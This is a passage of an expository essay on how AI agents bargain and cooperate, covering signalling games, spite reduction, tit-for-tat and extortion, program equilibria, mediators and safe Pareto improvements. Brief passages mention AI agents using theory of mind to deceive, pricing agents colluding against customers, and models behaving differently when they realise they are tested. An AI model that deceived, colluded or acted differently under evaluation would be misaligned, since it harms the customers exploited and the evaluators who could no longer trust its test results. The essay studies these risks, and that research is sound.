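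Averages of this kind can hide opposite reactions. RAND analysts studying how Russia might respond to US forces point out that the same build-up can deter an opportunistic power and provoke one that feels threatened. Jervis, in *Deterrence and Perception*, warns that deterrence is likely to misfire unless leaders understand how their counterparts see the world. Frederick and colleagues accept that leaders often misjudge this, but argue that a government that can't tell how its rival sees the world should still start from the historical averages and adjust them to the case at hand. That is a sensible way to improve the odds, but a policy that works on average can still be wrong for a particular rival.

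### Reassurance in small steps

Kydd proposes addressing this problem by taking a limited risk to find out what the rival is like. A state makes a cooperative move that a hostile state would lose too much by imitating, such as giving up weapons that are useful mainly for attack. If the rival does the same, each has some reason to trust the other with more.

Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested this idea with a game played for money. Two players play two rounds, each choosing in every round to cooperate or defect. In the second round, a benign player gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 for defecting on a cooperator, 1 if both defect and 0 for cooperating with a defector, in thirds of a dollar. A hostile player's payoffs differ only in that it gets 3 for defecting on a cooperator and 2 if both cooperate. First-round payoffs are the same numbers multiplied by α,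 so α sets how much a player risks in that round. Each player knows its own type and the probability *t* that the other is benign.

Cooperation in the first round is fully convincing if benign players choose it and hostile players don't. A hostile player who cooperates at first gives up α, whatever the other does, but has a chance *t* of fooling a benign counterpart in the second round and getting 3 instead of 1. That isn't worthwhile if α is at least 2*t*. A benign player who cooperates gains α + 2 over the two rounds if the counterpart is benign and loses α if it is hostile. If *t* is below one half, cooperating is worthwhile for a benign player as long as α is no more than 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*). This limit is always larger than 2*t*, so at some level of stakes only benign players cooperate, no matter how low trust is.

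But the range narrows quickly as *t* falls. If *t* is one third, the first-round stakes can be from two thirds to twice the size of the second-round stakes. If *t* is one tenth, they have to be between 20% and 25% of the second-round stakes. Players who misjudge each other's trust even slightly could easily miss that range.

Yoder and Haynes ran the game with 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, who played it many times with changing partners. As predicted, benign players made a larger share of the cooperative opening moves when α was higher, with fewer than 60% at α = 0.2 and nearly 85% at α = 2. Also as predicted, pairs of benign players cooperated most often in the second round when the first-round stakes had been intermediate, but they did so much less often than the theory predicts. When *t* was one third, benign pairs failed to cooperate in the second round 60–80% of the time,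 even at intermediate stakes.

A signal of this kind also fails the strict test of robustness, because a benign player who meets a hostile one loses α by making the first move. But unlike a general policy of conciliation, the signal limits that loss and lets the sender learn something before risking more.

### Training AI systems to compromise

Training an AI system to compromise changes a general disposition, which the system may then bring to every negotiation, whereas a diplomat can be soft with one rival and firm with the next. If the training only makes the system ask for less, it has the effect shown in the second row of the table above. The system does better with counterparts that have locked in high claims and a little worse with moderate ones, and opportunists can exploit it. The agents that Stastny and colleagues trained to switch between standards of fairness fit this pattern.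 They reached agreement more often, but on the counterpart's terms whenever it refused to switch.

An agent's training partners also matter. An overview from the Center on Long-Term Risk describes experiments with LOLA, a method in which each learning agent considers how its actions will affect what the other learns. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, agents from separate training runs cooperated about as well as agents that had trained together. But in a repeated game where two players want to coordinate but prefer different ways of doing so, agents from separate runs often reached outcomes that were worse for both than other possible outcomes. Each agent had apparently learned a way of cooperating that suited its own training partner. Rival developers train their systems separately, so the results from separate runs are a better indication of how well those systems would cooperate.

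Some changes to an agent's reasoning might avoid backfiring in this way because they appeal to a principle instead of a habit. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* cites simulations by Piatti and colleagues (2024) in which language-model agents shared a limited resource. The agents managed it more sustainably when they considered what would happen if everybody acted as they did. This is encouraging for a group whose members all reason this way, but an agent that does so alone may leave more for the others to take.

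### Making AI systems less spiteful

Another proposal is to remove motives that make conflict attractive. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton define spite as an intrinsic desire, at least under some conditions, to frustrate what others want. This includes vengefulness but not punishment meant purely to deter future wrongs.

Spite makes conflict less painful and winning more satisfying. In the version of the demand game where each party demands either 40 or 60, a spiteful agent might subtract half of its counterpart's payoff from its own. Conflict is then worth −20 to this agent instead of −40, because it counts the counterpart's loss of 40 as a gain of 20. Without spite, an agent demands 60 only if it puts the chance that its counterpart will do the same below 20%, but this much spite raises that threshold to 40%.

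Macé and colleagues suggest several ways training could produce a spiteful agent. If developers keep whichever agent scores highest relative to the others, an agent can get selected by harming the others. An agent may also learn spite by imitating vengeful people, or because a reputation for spite makes others give way. The remedies include selecting agents on their absolute scores, filtering the human examples they learn from, and leaving out games that are won by hurting the opponent.

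Suppose an agent thinks there is a 30% chance that its counterpart will demand 60. The agent demands 60 if it is spiteful and 40 if it is not. If the counterpart demands 60, removing the spite raises the agent's ordinary payoff by 80, from minus 40 to 40. If the counterpart demands 40, removing the spite lowers that payoff by 20. A counterpart that knows about the change may also demand more, and Macé and colleagues accept that systems which seem less spiteful may get worse offers.

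They expect this effect to be small, because other agents may not know what determines the system's preferences or may have already committed themselves. They also expect the intervention to matter most if attempts to give an AI system the right goals have failed, and humans would then have little reason to mind it getting worse deals. They consider reducing spite moderately more likely to do good than harm. The case is strongest for systems that would otherwise want to harm others for its own sake, because weakening that motive reduces deliberate harm even if no negotiation breaks down. The case is weaker for a well-intentioned system that faces observant and opportunistic rivals.

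### Abilities to punish and to commit

Reducing spite must not leave a system unable to punish anyone, because then nothing would deter opportunists. Macé and colleagues want AI systems to keep punishing uncooperative behaviour in some circumstances, and say developers will need good tests to distinguish justified punishment from spite. Ordinary training may not provide these tests. If two agents cooperate because each threatens to retaliate forever, neither has to carry out its threat, so nothing in training discourages threats that are far too harsh.

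Harsh punishment deters a counterpart that observes moves accurately and is tempted to cheat, but it is dangerous with a well-meaning counterpart if either side can misread the other. Suppose each side mistakes one cooperative move in a hundred for a betrayal and responds to any betrayal by retaliating forever. The chance that the two are still cooperating after 100 rounds is 0.99^200, or about 13%.

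The ability to make binding commitments can also help or backfire, depending on the counterpart's strategy. A party can use it to reassure a counterpart that would cooperate if it felt safe, or to extract more from one that has not yet committed. But if the counterpart has already bound itself to an incompatible demand, committing too guarantees conflict.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Back-fire Risks*, part of an online course, calls such abilities dual-use, a term that arms-control officials first applied to goods with both civilian and military uses. Besides commitment and punishment, the course lists theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want. An agent needs it to find a deal that suits both sides, but can also use it to deceive. Almost anything that gives an agent influence over others can serve either purpose, and would make an AI system with bad goals more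 dangerous.

Even successful cooperation can harm outsiders. For example, AI systems that set prices for competing shops could cooperate perfectly at the expense of the shops' customers. The course recommends developing protective abilities before dangerous ones where possible, but leaves open what this would mean for research on cooperation.

### Why simple games are a poor test

Researchers could try to determine which dispositions are safe by having AI systems play the Prisoner's Dilemma and similar games. The Cooperative AI Foundation doubts that this would tell us much about high-stakes negotiations. The games are very simple, and in more complicated ones it is hard to separate willingness to cooperate from general reasoning skill. Language models also respond strongly to how the situation is worded, even if the payoffs stay the same. Their training data probably includes discussions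 of the classic games, so a model may cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma because it recognizes the game.

Another objection is that language models were not very strategic. An agent that didn't exploit its partner may have missed the opportunity, and might behave differently once it was better at pursuing its goals. This criticism fits models from 2025 and earlier better than their successors, but it still applies to conclusions drawn from the older experiments. The remaining difficulty, even with more capable models, is that a model may behave differently if it realizes it is being tested.

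The Foundation proposes to study one property of an agent at a time, across many tasks. These properties include how easily others can exploit the agent, whether it keeps promises that go against its interests, how well it judges who is trustworthy, and what it assumes about strangers. Researchers would measure each property and separately work out how it affects the outcome when agents meet. They would then check their predictions in simulated negotiations. The Foundation doesn't claim that any of these properties is good in itself, because its value depends on the agent's other properties and on where developers use the agent.

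DiGiovanni plans even narrower tests, designed to catch clear mistakes, such as a model recommending an irreversible commitment without considering safer alternatives. One reason DiGiovanni gives for this narrow focus is that trying to change how AI systems bargain could have large, harmful side effects.

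## Cooperation that depends on what the other party does

No unconditional change in a party's demands is safe against every counterpart, but the party can choose whom to be generous to. The oldest proposal is to cooperate only with those who cooperate. It works best in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where both players agree on what cooperation means. In a common version, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0.

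In a single round, defecting earns 1 point more than cooperating, whatever the counterpart does. Over many rounds, a player can reward or punish earlier moves. The best-known strategy, tit-for-tat, cooperates in the first round and then copies the counterpart's previous move. A counterpart that always defects can exploit tit-for-tat only in the first round. To exploit it again, a counterpart must first cooperate while tit-for-tat defects, which makes up for the earlier loss. Tit-for-tat therefore never ends a game more than 4 points behind.

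Tit-for-tat never finishes a game ahead of its opponent, but it won the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod held around 1980, in which strategies from many researchers played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another. The highest total score won, and tit-for-tat gained from cooperating with many of the other entries while losing little to the rest.

Tit-for-tat is not a strictly robust replacement for always defecting. It scores 1 less than always defecting in the first round against a permanent defector, and 1 less in every round against a counterpart that always cooperates. The first loss is trivial in a long game, but the second grows with the number of rounds.

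### Mistakes and forgiveness

Tit-for-tat copes badly with accidents. In the table, two tit-for-tat players are cooperating until A defects by mistake in round 3.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's move | cooperate | cooperate | defect (mistake) | cooperate | defect | cooperate |
| B's move | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate | defect | cooperate | defect |
| A's payoff | 3 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
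| B's payoff | 3 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

B defects in round 4 to punish the mistake, A defects in round 5 to punish B's defection, and so on. Each player now averages 2 instead of 3. A second mistake may restore cooperation, but it may also leave both players defecting. If both make mistakes, however rarely, they spend a quarter of a very long game in each of the four possible outcomes, so each again averages 2.

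One remedy is to forgive some defections at random, a strategy called Generous Tit-for-Tat. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* lists it as the next champion after tit-for-tat, followed by "win-stay, lose-shift". A win-stay, lose-shift player repeats its last move after a payoff of 3 or 4 and switches after a payoff of 0 or 1. The table compares the three strategies, with the generous player forgiving one defection in four.

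| Strategy | After one mistake between two copies | Its average against a permanent defector | The defector's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | Retaliation until another mistake | 1 | 1 |
| Generous Tit-for-Tat | Three retaliations on average | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | One round of mutual defection, then cooperation | 0.5 | 2.5 |

The strategies that recover better from mistakes also give more away to a defector, which limits how forgiving a player should be. If the player forgives a fraction *g* of defections, a permanent defector averages 1 + 3*g*, which exceeds the 3 from mutual cooperation once *g* is above two thirds. Below that limit, the best level of forgiveness depends on how often well-meaning counterparts defect by mistake and how common permanent defectors are.

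### Extortion

For decades, research on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma mostly concerned how cooperation could survive. In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson found that a player could also use reciprocity to exploit the other. As *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* explains, they proved that a player who looks only at the previous round can impose a fixed linear relationship between the two players' long-run payoffs.

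An extortionate player uses this to claim a larger share of the gains from cooperation. For example, suppose a player cooperates with probability 80% after a round in which both cooperated, 30% after cooperating alone, 50% after defecting alone, and never after both defected. In the long run, this player's gain over the mutual-defection payoff of 1 is twice the counterpart's gain, whatever the counterpart does. The counterpart earns the most by always cooperating, which gives it about 2.14 per round and the extortioner about 3.29. *The evolutionary extortion game of multiple groups in hypernetworks* describes tit-for-tat as the special case in which this ratio is 1, so both players gain equally.

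If tit-for-tat meets this extortioner, the two end up defecting forever and get 1 each per round. This denies the extortioner its larger share, but tit-for-tat gets about 1.14 less per round than it would by giving in. Holding out is worthwhile only if the extortioner might change its strategy. *Outlearning extortioners* argues that "unbending" strategies can foster fairness and cooperation in this way.

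People don't always resist extortion. In the experiments reported in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, human subjects played against programs that were either generous or extortionate. Extortion earned more than generosity if the game was long enough and the subjects knew they were facing a computer. Once the subjects had learned how the programs behaved, they cooperated about equally often with both kinds, and more than half of the extortionate programs ended up averaging more than they would have from mutual cooperation. But these subjects had little reason to resist, because resistance can't change the behavior of a program with a fixed rule. They might have held out longer against a person.

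### Learning what the counterpart is like

A player could try to learn which kind of counterpart it faces and adjust. Such learning is usually measured by regret, which is how much better the player would have done with the best fixed action if the counterpart's moves had stayed the same. By this measure, defecting is always the best action in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A learner that minimizes regret gets 1 per round against tit-for-tat, when it could have got 3 by cooperating. According to *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026), one early deviation can change a counterpart's play long afterwards, even if each player remembers only a few rounds.

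Powers and Shoham (2004), in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, proposed three stricter criteria. Against every counterpart in a chosen target class, a learner should do nearly as well as the best possible reply. Against a copy of itself, it should get at least about as much as in some equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both players. Against any counterpart, it should get close to its security value, the most it can guarantee itself. The security value is 1 per round in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 0 in the demand game.

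The target class can't include every possible counterpart. In *Learning against opponents with bounded memory*, Powers and Shoham give the example of a learner whose counterpart either always cooperates or plays "grim trigger", which means cooperating until the other player defects and then defecting forever. The best reply to the first is to always defect, which earns 4 per round, and the best reply to the second is to always cooperate, which earns 3. The learner can tell them apart only by defecting, after which a grim-trigger counterpart will never cooperate again. Powers and Shoham therefore either exclude unforgiving counterparts or compare the learner only with what was still achievable after its early experiments.

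Their algorithm, Manipulator, meets all three criteria against counterparts that react only to the last few rounds, but the training period it needs grows exponentially with the number of rounds they remember. It begins by offering a deal and punishing refusal, switches to a learned best reply if that works better against the counterpart, and falls back on its security strategy if its payoffs drop too low. In tests on many kinds of game, it earned more than any rival algorithm when playing a copy of itself. Another algorithm beat it in the Prisoner's Dilemma by waiting longer for counterparts to yield, but did badly in games where it needed to adapt.

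### Adapting without inviting exploitation

A player that learns the best reply to any strategy rewards counterparts that refuse to adapt. *Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games* (DiGiovanni and Tewari, 2021) illustrates this with a game of Chicken that gives each player 0.5 if both swerve and 0 if both dare. If only one dares, that player gets 1 and the other gets 0.25. When the counterpart always dares, the learner learns to swerve, and the counterpart then gets 1 in every round.

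The algorithm, LAFF ("Lead and Follow Fairly"), counts an outcome as fair if the smaller of the two players' gains over their security values is as large as possible. In this game, that means tossing a coin to decide who dares, which is worth 0.625 to each player. LAFF starts by learning a best reply, but if this earns less than its fair share, it plays its part in the coin toss regardless of what the counterpart does. A counterpart that keeps daring then gets 1 half the time and 0 the other half. It averages 0.5, less than the 0.625 it would get by following the coin. LAFF itself drops to 0.125, half of what it would have got by always swerving.

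LAFF tries to exploit its counterpart before it offers the fair deal. It first demands the deal most favourable to itself that it can enforce, and it sticks with that demand if the counterpart gives in.

DiGiovanni and Tewari prove that, with high probability, LAFF's average shortfall from a suitable benchmark shrinks towards zero against several classes of counterpart:

- Counterparts with a fixed rule based on the last few rounds, if the rule allows LAFF its fair share.
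- Learners that adapt to LAFF and accept either any enforceable deal or only the fair one.
- Unpredictable counterparts, for which the benchmark is only LAFF's security value. This class excludes those that do too well against LAFF's cautious play, since they might be exploiting it.

A fixed-rule counterpart that tries to exploit LAFF also provably can't keep averaging more than its fair share. The proofs assume that the game is long, and that both players know all the payoffs and can act on a shared random signal. They also assume that the fair outcome is enforceable and that fixed-rule counterparts take every action with positive probability.

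In simulations of 11 games, an algorithm that bullied its partners averaged 0.85 to 0.91 against an ordinary learner but only 0.61 against LAFF, which resists bullying. LAFF also scored lower against the bully than the ordinary learner did, averaging 0.49 to 0.55 compared with 0.63 to 0.68. LAFF is therefore the better choice if it discourages people from deploying bullies, but the worse one if the other party has already deployed one. Two copies of LAFF did well together, averaging 0.77 and 0.74. Neither user could have gained by switching to another algorithm in the test, but this was also true when a bully was paired with an ordinary learner. In three games, LAFF repeatedly fell short against counterparts it should have handled, possibly because its tests for when to change approach are hard to tune.

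### Programs that read each other

A player can retaliate only if there is another round. In a one-shot game, a player might instead read the other player's strategy before acting. Game theorists model this by having each player submit a computer program, which receives the other program's source code and then chooses a move.

The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. It is safe because an exact copy will cooperate too. If both players submit it, each gets 3, and a player who submitted anything else would get at most 1. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls this program CliqueBot and points out that it is brittle. Two versions that differ only in the name of a variable would defect against each other, and a population of such programs would split into cliques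 that cooperate only among themselves.

Barasz and colleagues study a more flexible program, FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its counterpart will cooperate with it. FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, as long as the axioms it reasons from are sound. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, which is less obvious because each looks for a proof about the other. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic. If one can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then one can prove the statement itself.

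If the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot" has a proof, FairBot will find the proof and cooperate, which makes the statement true. This implication follows from FairBot's definition, so it is provable. By Löb's theorem, the statement is then provable too, so both FairBots find the proof and cooperate. This works even if the two programs are written in different programming languages. A practical version can stop searching at some maximum proof length, as long as that maximum is high enough.

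FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, and so gets 3 where a defector would get 4. Barasz and colleagues fix this with PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against one that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself, but defects against programs that always cooperate.

A program can also simulate its counterpart and copy what it does. If both programs do this, each simulates the other simulating it, without end. Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) solves this problem by having the program cooperate without simulating anything with a small probability ε, and otherwise copy the counterpart's move against it. If ε is 5%, a chain of simulations between two such programs ends after about 20 steps on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, and each of the others copies the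 one it simulates, so they all cooperate.

The program resembles tit-for-tat, but it responds to the simulation instead of the previous round. It also resembles generous tit-for-tat, because it sometimes cooperates with defectors. A permanent defector averages 1 + 3ε against it, so ε must be below two thirds, the same limit that applies to forgiveness.

Oesterheld (2022) proves in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* that FairBot, PrudentBot, the simulating program and a close variant of FairBot also cooperate in any pairing, if PrudentBot accounts for the small probability ε. CliqueBot cooperates with none of them. Developers who each chose one of the flexible designs would therefore not need to agree on which one.

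Both approaches have limits. According to *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), programs that simulate each other can sustain any feasible outcome that gives every player more than it could secure alone if they share a source of random numbers, but not all of these outcomes otherwise. Proofs about the counterpart's output may be impossible to find if it is a large neural network. Barasz and colleagues add that perfectly reliable exchange of source code is artificial. They also show that no program does best against all others, because for any program someone could write another that cooperates with every program except that one.

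### Reciprocity with different ideas of fairness

In bargaining, it is no longer clear what counts as cooperating. Barasz and colleagues note that programs like FairBot turn other games into coordination or bargaining problems but do not provide a way to solve them. If one program accepts only a 60–40 split and the other only an even one, neither will find any cooperation to reciprocate, even if each can read the other's code perfectly. Programs could be written to renegotiate when their demands conflict, but they would still need an initial demand.

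Reasonable standards can favor different outcomes, as in a game that Stastny and colleagues used. If the two players make the same choice, they get either 4 and 1 or 2 each, depending on which choice it is. The first option has the larger total, 5 against 4, but the second is better for the worse-off player. Tossing a coin between them gives averages of 3 and 1.5, which is best by Nash's standard of maximizing the product of the players' gains. A player can defend any of these three options as impartial.

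Stastny and colleagues trained agents that cooperate according to a given standard and punish defection, much like tit-for-tat. When paired with partners from separate training runs, agents did slightly worse than with their own training partners if both had the same standard, and much worse if their standards differed. In one game, two agents collected coins on a grid. They earned the most in total by always collecting certain coins together, but this favoured one of them. An agent that cared about equality therefore sometimes took a coin for itself to even things out, and an agent that cared about the total treated this as defection and punished it.

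To prevent such misunderstandings, Stastny and colleagues had agents check whether a counterpart was following another acceptable standard before punishing it. If so, the agent picked again from its own list of acceptable standards. Coordination then failed only if the two lists had nothing in common, but a stubborn counterpart could still decide which standard both used.

Some demands are easier to refuse because no impartial standard supports them. If the possible payoffs were either 15 and 10 or 1 and 11, no such standard would favour the second pair, so a player could reject it without offending any fair-minded counterpart. In the experiments, however, each agent knew the other's payoffs. Where payoffs are private, a player could present a greedy demand as a different idea of fairness.

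### Mediators and contracts

The parties can also use a mediator, a third party that acts for anyone who delegates to it, following a plan that everyone can read in advance. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the mediator might cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. Delegating then gives a player 3 instead of 1 if the counterpart also delegates, and the same payoff as defecting if the counterpart acts for itself. With the counterpart's strategy held fixed, switching from defection to delegation therefore never lowers a player's own payoff, so the switch is robust by that measure.

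A contract changes the payoffs instead. If a lone defector has to pay the cooperator 2, the defector keeps 2 and the cooperator gets 2. Cooperating is then better whatever the other player does, but the contract takes effect only if both players accept it.

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared these arrangements with repetition and reputation, using six language models in four social dilemmas. They told each model to maximize its own points. The models proposed the designs for mediation and contracts and voted on which to use. On the table's scale, 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The last column shows the results after a simulation in which higher-scoring models became more common.

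| Arrangement | Average with equal numbers of each model | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Reputation, with partners' partners included | 0.227 | not measured |
| Reputation, with the partner's own record only | 0.321 | not measured |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

In theory, almost all of these arrangements can sustain full cooperation among rational players. But everyone defecting is also an equilibrium under each of them, so the theory doesn't predict which outcome the models will reach. Reputation worked especially badly. The models cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record.

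The averages also hide large differences between models. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.138, which is possible only if other models end up worse off, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.557. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" in this setting. GPT-4o, the oldest model, scored only 0.243 under mediation, partly because it chose at random even after identifying delegation as the better option. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

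In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde cautions that the ranking applies to these particular implementations and could change with other ways of choosing a mediator or presenting a reputation. Researchers have yet to test how these arrangements perform against deceptive or exploitative adversaries, or whether stronger agents can use them to exploit weaker ones.

The four dilemmas also have an obvious cooperative outcome, which the demand game lacks. A mediator that splits the 100 evenly whenever both parties delegate would prevent conflict, but a party that could have demanded 60 and got it would lose 10 by delegating. Two parties that both expected to get 60 would turn the mediator down, like the drivers who each rejected a coin toss.

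## Safe Pareto improvements

An even-handed mediator fails in the demand game because it replaces the parties' demands with its own split. Another approach leaves the demands alone and changes what happens when they are incompatible. Two governments might bargain as they would have anyway, but agree that if negotiations fail, they will simulate a war and honour the result. A party that would have got 60 still gets 60, and the parties don't have to agree on a fair split. DiGiovanni mentions single combat, in which two champions fight in place of their armies, as an imperfect historical precedent.

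Such a change is a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) if no party can lose by it, however the parties would have bargained. Let *p* be a list of strategies, one for each party, and let *f* be a transformation that turns any such list into a new one. Then *f* is an SPI over a set *P* of lists if, for every *p* in *P*,

*u*ᵢ(*f*(*p*)) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*p*) for every party *i*.

The set *P* covers a party's own strategies as well as its counterpart's, since a party may not know its own baseline.

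Whether a change is an SPI depends on what *P* contains. If the only possibility is that both parties demand 60, an agreement to split the 100 evenly is an SPI, since it gives each party 50 instead of minus 40. If one party might demand 60 and the other 40, the same agreement is not an SPI, since in that case it would give the first party 50 instead of 60. An agreement that reduces each party's loss from conflict from 40 to 10 is an SPI for every pair of fixed demands.

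### Keeping the demands the same

The agreement to make conflict less harmful is demand-preserving, unlike the even split. DiGiovanni's working definition requires every party *i* to make the same demand after the change as before it, so *d*(*f*(*p*)ᵢ) = *d*(*p*ᵢ), where *d* is the demand that a strategy makes. Not every SPI meets this requirement. The even split is an SPI when both parties were certain to demand 60, even though it changes their demands. A change that makes conflict more harmful can preserve demands without being an SPI.

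In one of DiGiovanni's examples, A and B negotiate over the values of a future AI system. A demands half the influence over those values. B demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if A refuses. The demands add up to 130%, so B sets off the device. Under the SPI, both make the same demands, but if they fail to agree, each attempts to seize control without using doomsday devices. The result is still a conflict, perhaps a violent one, but both parties prefer it to the device being set off.

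Preserving demands prevents the two direct ways an intervention can backfire. It causes no new conflicts, because B demands no more than before, and B can't gain from A's restraint, because A demands no less. But preserving demands doesn't stop a party from choosing a higher demand in the first place because it expects conflict to do little harm.

### Negotiating through delegates

Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced SPIs with an example in which two countries dispute a desert. Each country's parliament appoints a commission, which decides whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army. Each country gets −3 from a war, and 1 if both demand the desert without armies. An armed country can invade an unarmed one, so raising an army strictly dominates not raising one, meaning it is better whatever the other country does.

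By default, each parliament tells its commission to make whatever demands the commission thinks best, and war is one possible result. A mutual ban on armies would prevent war but would also change the bargaining. Each commission could then demand the desert at little risk, so a country whose rival would otherwise have backed down might have to share.

The parliaments avoid this problem by adding a second instruction to the ban. Each tells its commission to treat a clash of unarmed demands as being as bad as war. A parliament could do this by scoring such a clash at minus 3 when it rewards the commission, although the country's actual payoff is 1. Each parliament's instructions are public and binding, but they take effect only if the other parliament gives the same ones.

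To show that neither country can lose, Oesterheld and Conitzer make two assumptions about the commissions:

- They never take strictly dominated actions, and removing those actions from the game doesn't affect what they do.
- They play isomorphic games in the same way. Two games are isomorphic if each player's actions in one can be paired with its actions in the other so that its payoffs differ only by a positive multiplier and a constant.

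The first assumption implies that the commissions play the original game as if they had to raise armies, so they choose only between demanding and refraining. Under the new instructions, they make the same choice without armies, and their reward scale assigns the same payoffs to each combination of choices. The second assumption then implies that each commission demands the desert under the new instructions exactly when it would have done so by default. If only one commission would have demanded the desert, its country still gets it, and if neither would have, both still refrain. If both would have demanded it, they still do, but each country gets 1 instead of minus 3.

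The parliaments don't need to know how likely war was. If war would have broken out one time in sixteen, as in the game's symmetric equilibrium, each country gains 0.25 on average. If war was certain, each gains 4, and if war was impossible, neither country gains or loses anything.

### How safe the assumptions are

The guarantee depends on both assumptions. The first is hard to dispute for a competent player who can see that one action is always worse than another. But a game may need several rounds of elimination, in which an action becomes dominated only after others have been eliminated. Each player must then rely on the others to reason in the same way.

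The second assumption is more doubtful. Language models are sensitive to wording, so they may play isomorphic games differently, and people might too. A commission that knows an unarmed clash is harmless could become bolder despite its reward scale, and the rival country might then have to share a desert it would otherwise have won outright. The assumption is more plausible for a delegate that cares only about the payoffs it receives.

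Some games can be paired with each other in more than one way. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that every valid pairing gives the players the same payoffs, so if nobody loses under one pairing, nobody loses under any other.

Finding an SPI can take a lot of computation. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that deciding whether a game has one under these assumptions is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large game. The parliaments must find a set of actions that matches the default game in shape and is at least as good for both countries in every outcome. If each player has nine actions and four survive elimination, each player can pair those four with actions from the full game in 3,024 ways, which gives about nine million combinations for two players. Games of this size are still manageable, and Sauerberg and Oesterheld searched many thousands of them on a laptop.

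Checking a guarantee can also be hard if the assumptions linking different games are arbitrary. For natural assumptions such as the two above, Oesterheld and Conitzer showed in 2025 that simple steps are enough to derive every valid guarantee. One such step is to infer that the first game is linked to the third if the first is linked to the second and the second to the third.

Most of these schemes need both parties, but sometimes one party can create an SPI by changing only its own delegate. In another of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, two robots choose between two projects. Each owner prefers a different project, but the robots work better if they choose the same one. Robot 1 also has an incentive to steal a shared resource, so Robot 2 guards it closely, which slows both robots down. If Robot 1's owner commits Robot 1 to not stealing, Robot 2 no longer needs to guard the resource.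 With suitable instructions to Robot 1, the dispute over projects keeps its original structure and both owners do better.

### Token games

An altered reward scale works only if each side can verify how the other's delegate makes decisions. A secret bonus for toughness, for instance, would undermine the arrangement. People who negotiate for themselves have an even harder problem, since they can't prove that they have come to dislike a harmless outcome as much as a war. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) therefore studies commitments whose violation an observer could detect afterwards, so that a court could enforce them.

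One such arrangement is a token game. Each player privately writes an action on a piece of paper, and then both reveal their papers. Writing an action has no effect in itself, but the players have promised in advance what they will actually do for each combination of written actions.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld illustrate this in their 2026 paper with a version of Chicken in which driver B can also concede.

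| | B dares | B swerves | B concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dares | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| A swerves | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

B always does better by swerving than by conceding, so by default B never concedes. But conceding produces a total of 8, while every other outcome without a crash produces 6. If A can compensate B for conceding, they can share the 2 extra points.

In the token game, every default payoff *v* becomes 0.5*v* + 2.5. The drivers deliver the new payoffs as follows.

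| What the drivers write | Default payoffs | New payoffs | What the drivers then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both write "dare" | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Both dare with probability 5/12, and otherwise both swerve |
| A writes "dare", B writes "swerve" | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | A dares, B concedes, and A pays B 3 |
| A writes "swerve", B writes "dare" | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | B concedes, and A pays B 5 |
| Both write "swerve" | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | B concedes, and A pays B 4 |

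The lottery in the first row gives each driver −9 × 5/12 + 3 × 7/12 = −2 on average. The other rows divide the 8 points that conceding produces.

The drivers have the same incentives as in ordinary Chicken. If *q* is the chance that the other driver writes "dare", writing "dare" is worth 5 − 7*q* on average and writing "swerve" is worth 4 − *q*. Writing "dare" is better if *q* is below 1/6, which is also the threshold for daring in ordinary Chicken. Each driver should therefore write the move they would have made in that game.

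The drivers also don't have to agree on who would have won. A driver who expects to average *E* in the original game expects 0.5*E* + 2.5 in the token game, a gain of (5 − *E*)/2. The gain is never negative, because neither driver can get more than 5 by default. Suppose each driver expects a 90% chance of winning and a 10% chance of a crash. Each expects 3.6 by default and would reject a coin toss worth 3, but expects 4.3 from the token game. A driver who is certain of winning expects 5 either way and has no reason to refuse. If both are certain of winning, both write "dare" and each gets −2 on average instead of −9.

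The promise has to include a 5/12 chance of a real crash because removing the danger would change what the drivers write. Suppose they agreed instead that both would swerve if both wrote "dare", for 3 each. Writing "dare" would then be at least as good as writing "swerve" whatever the other driver wrote, so both would write it, and a driver who would otherwise have won 5 would get only 3. To avoid this, the danger has to shrink in proportion to everything else. Once both have written "dare", both would prefer to cancel the lottery, so the promise must be one that they can't undo together.

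### When no such improvement exists

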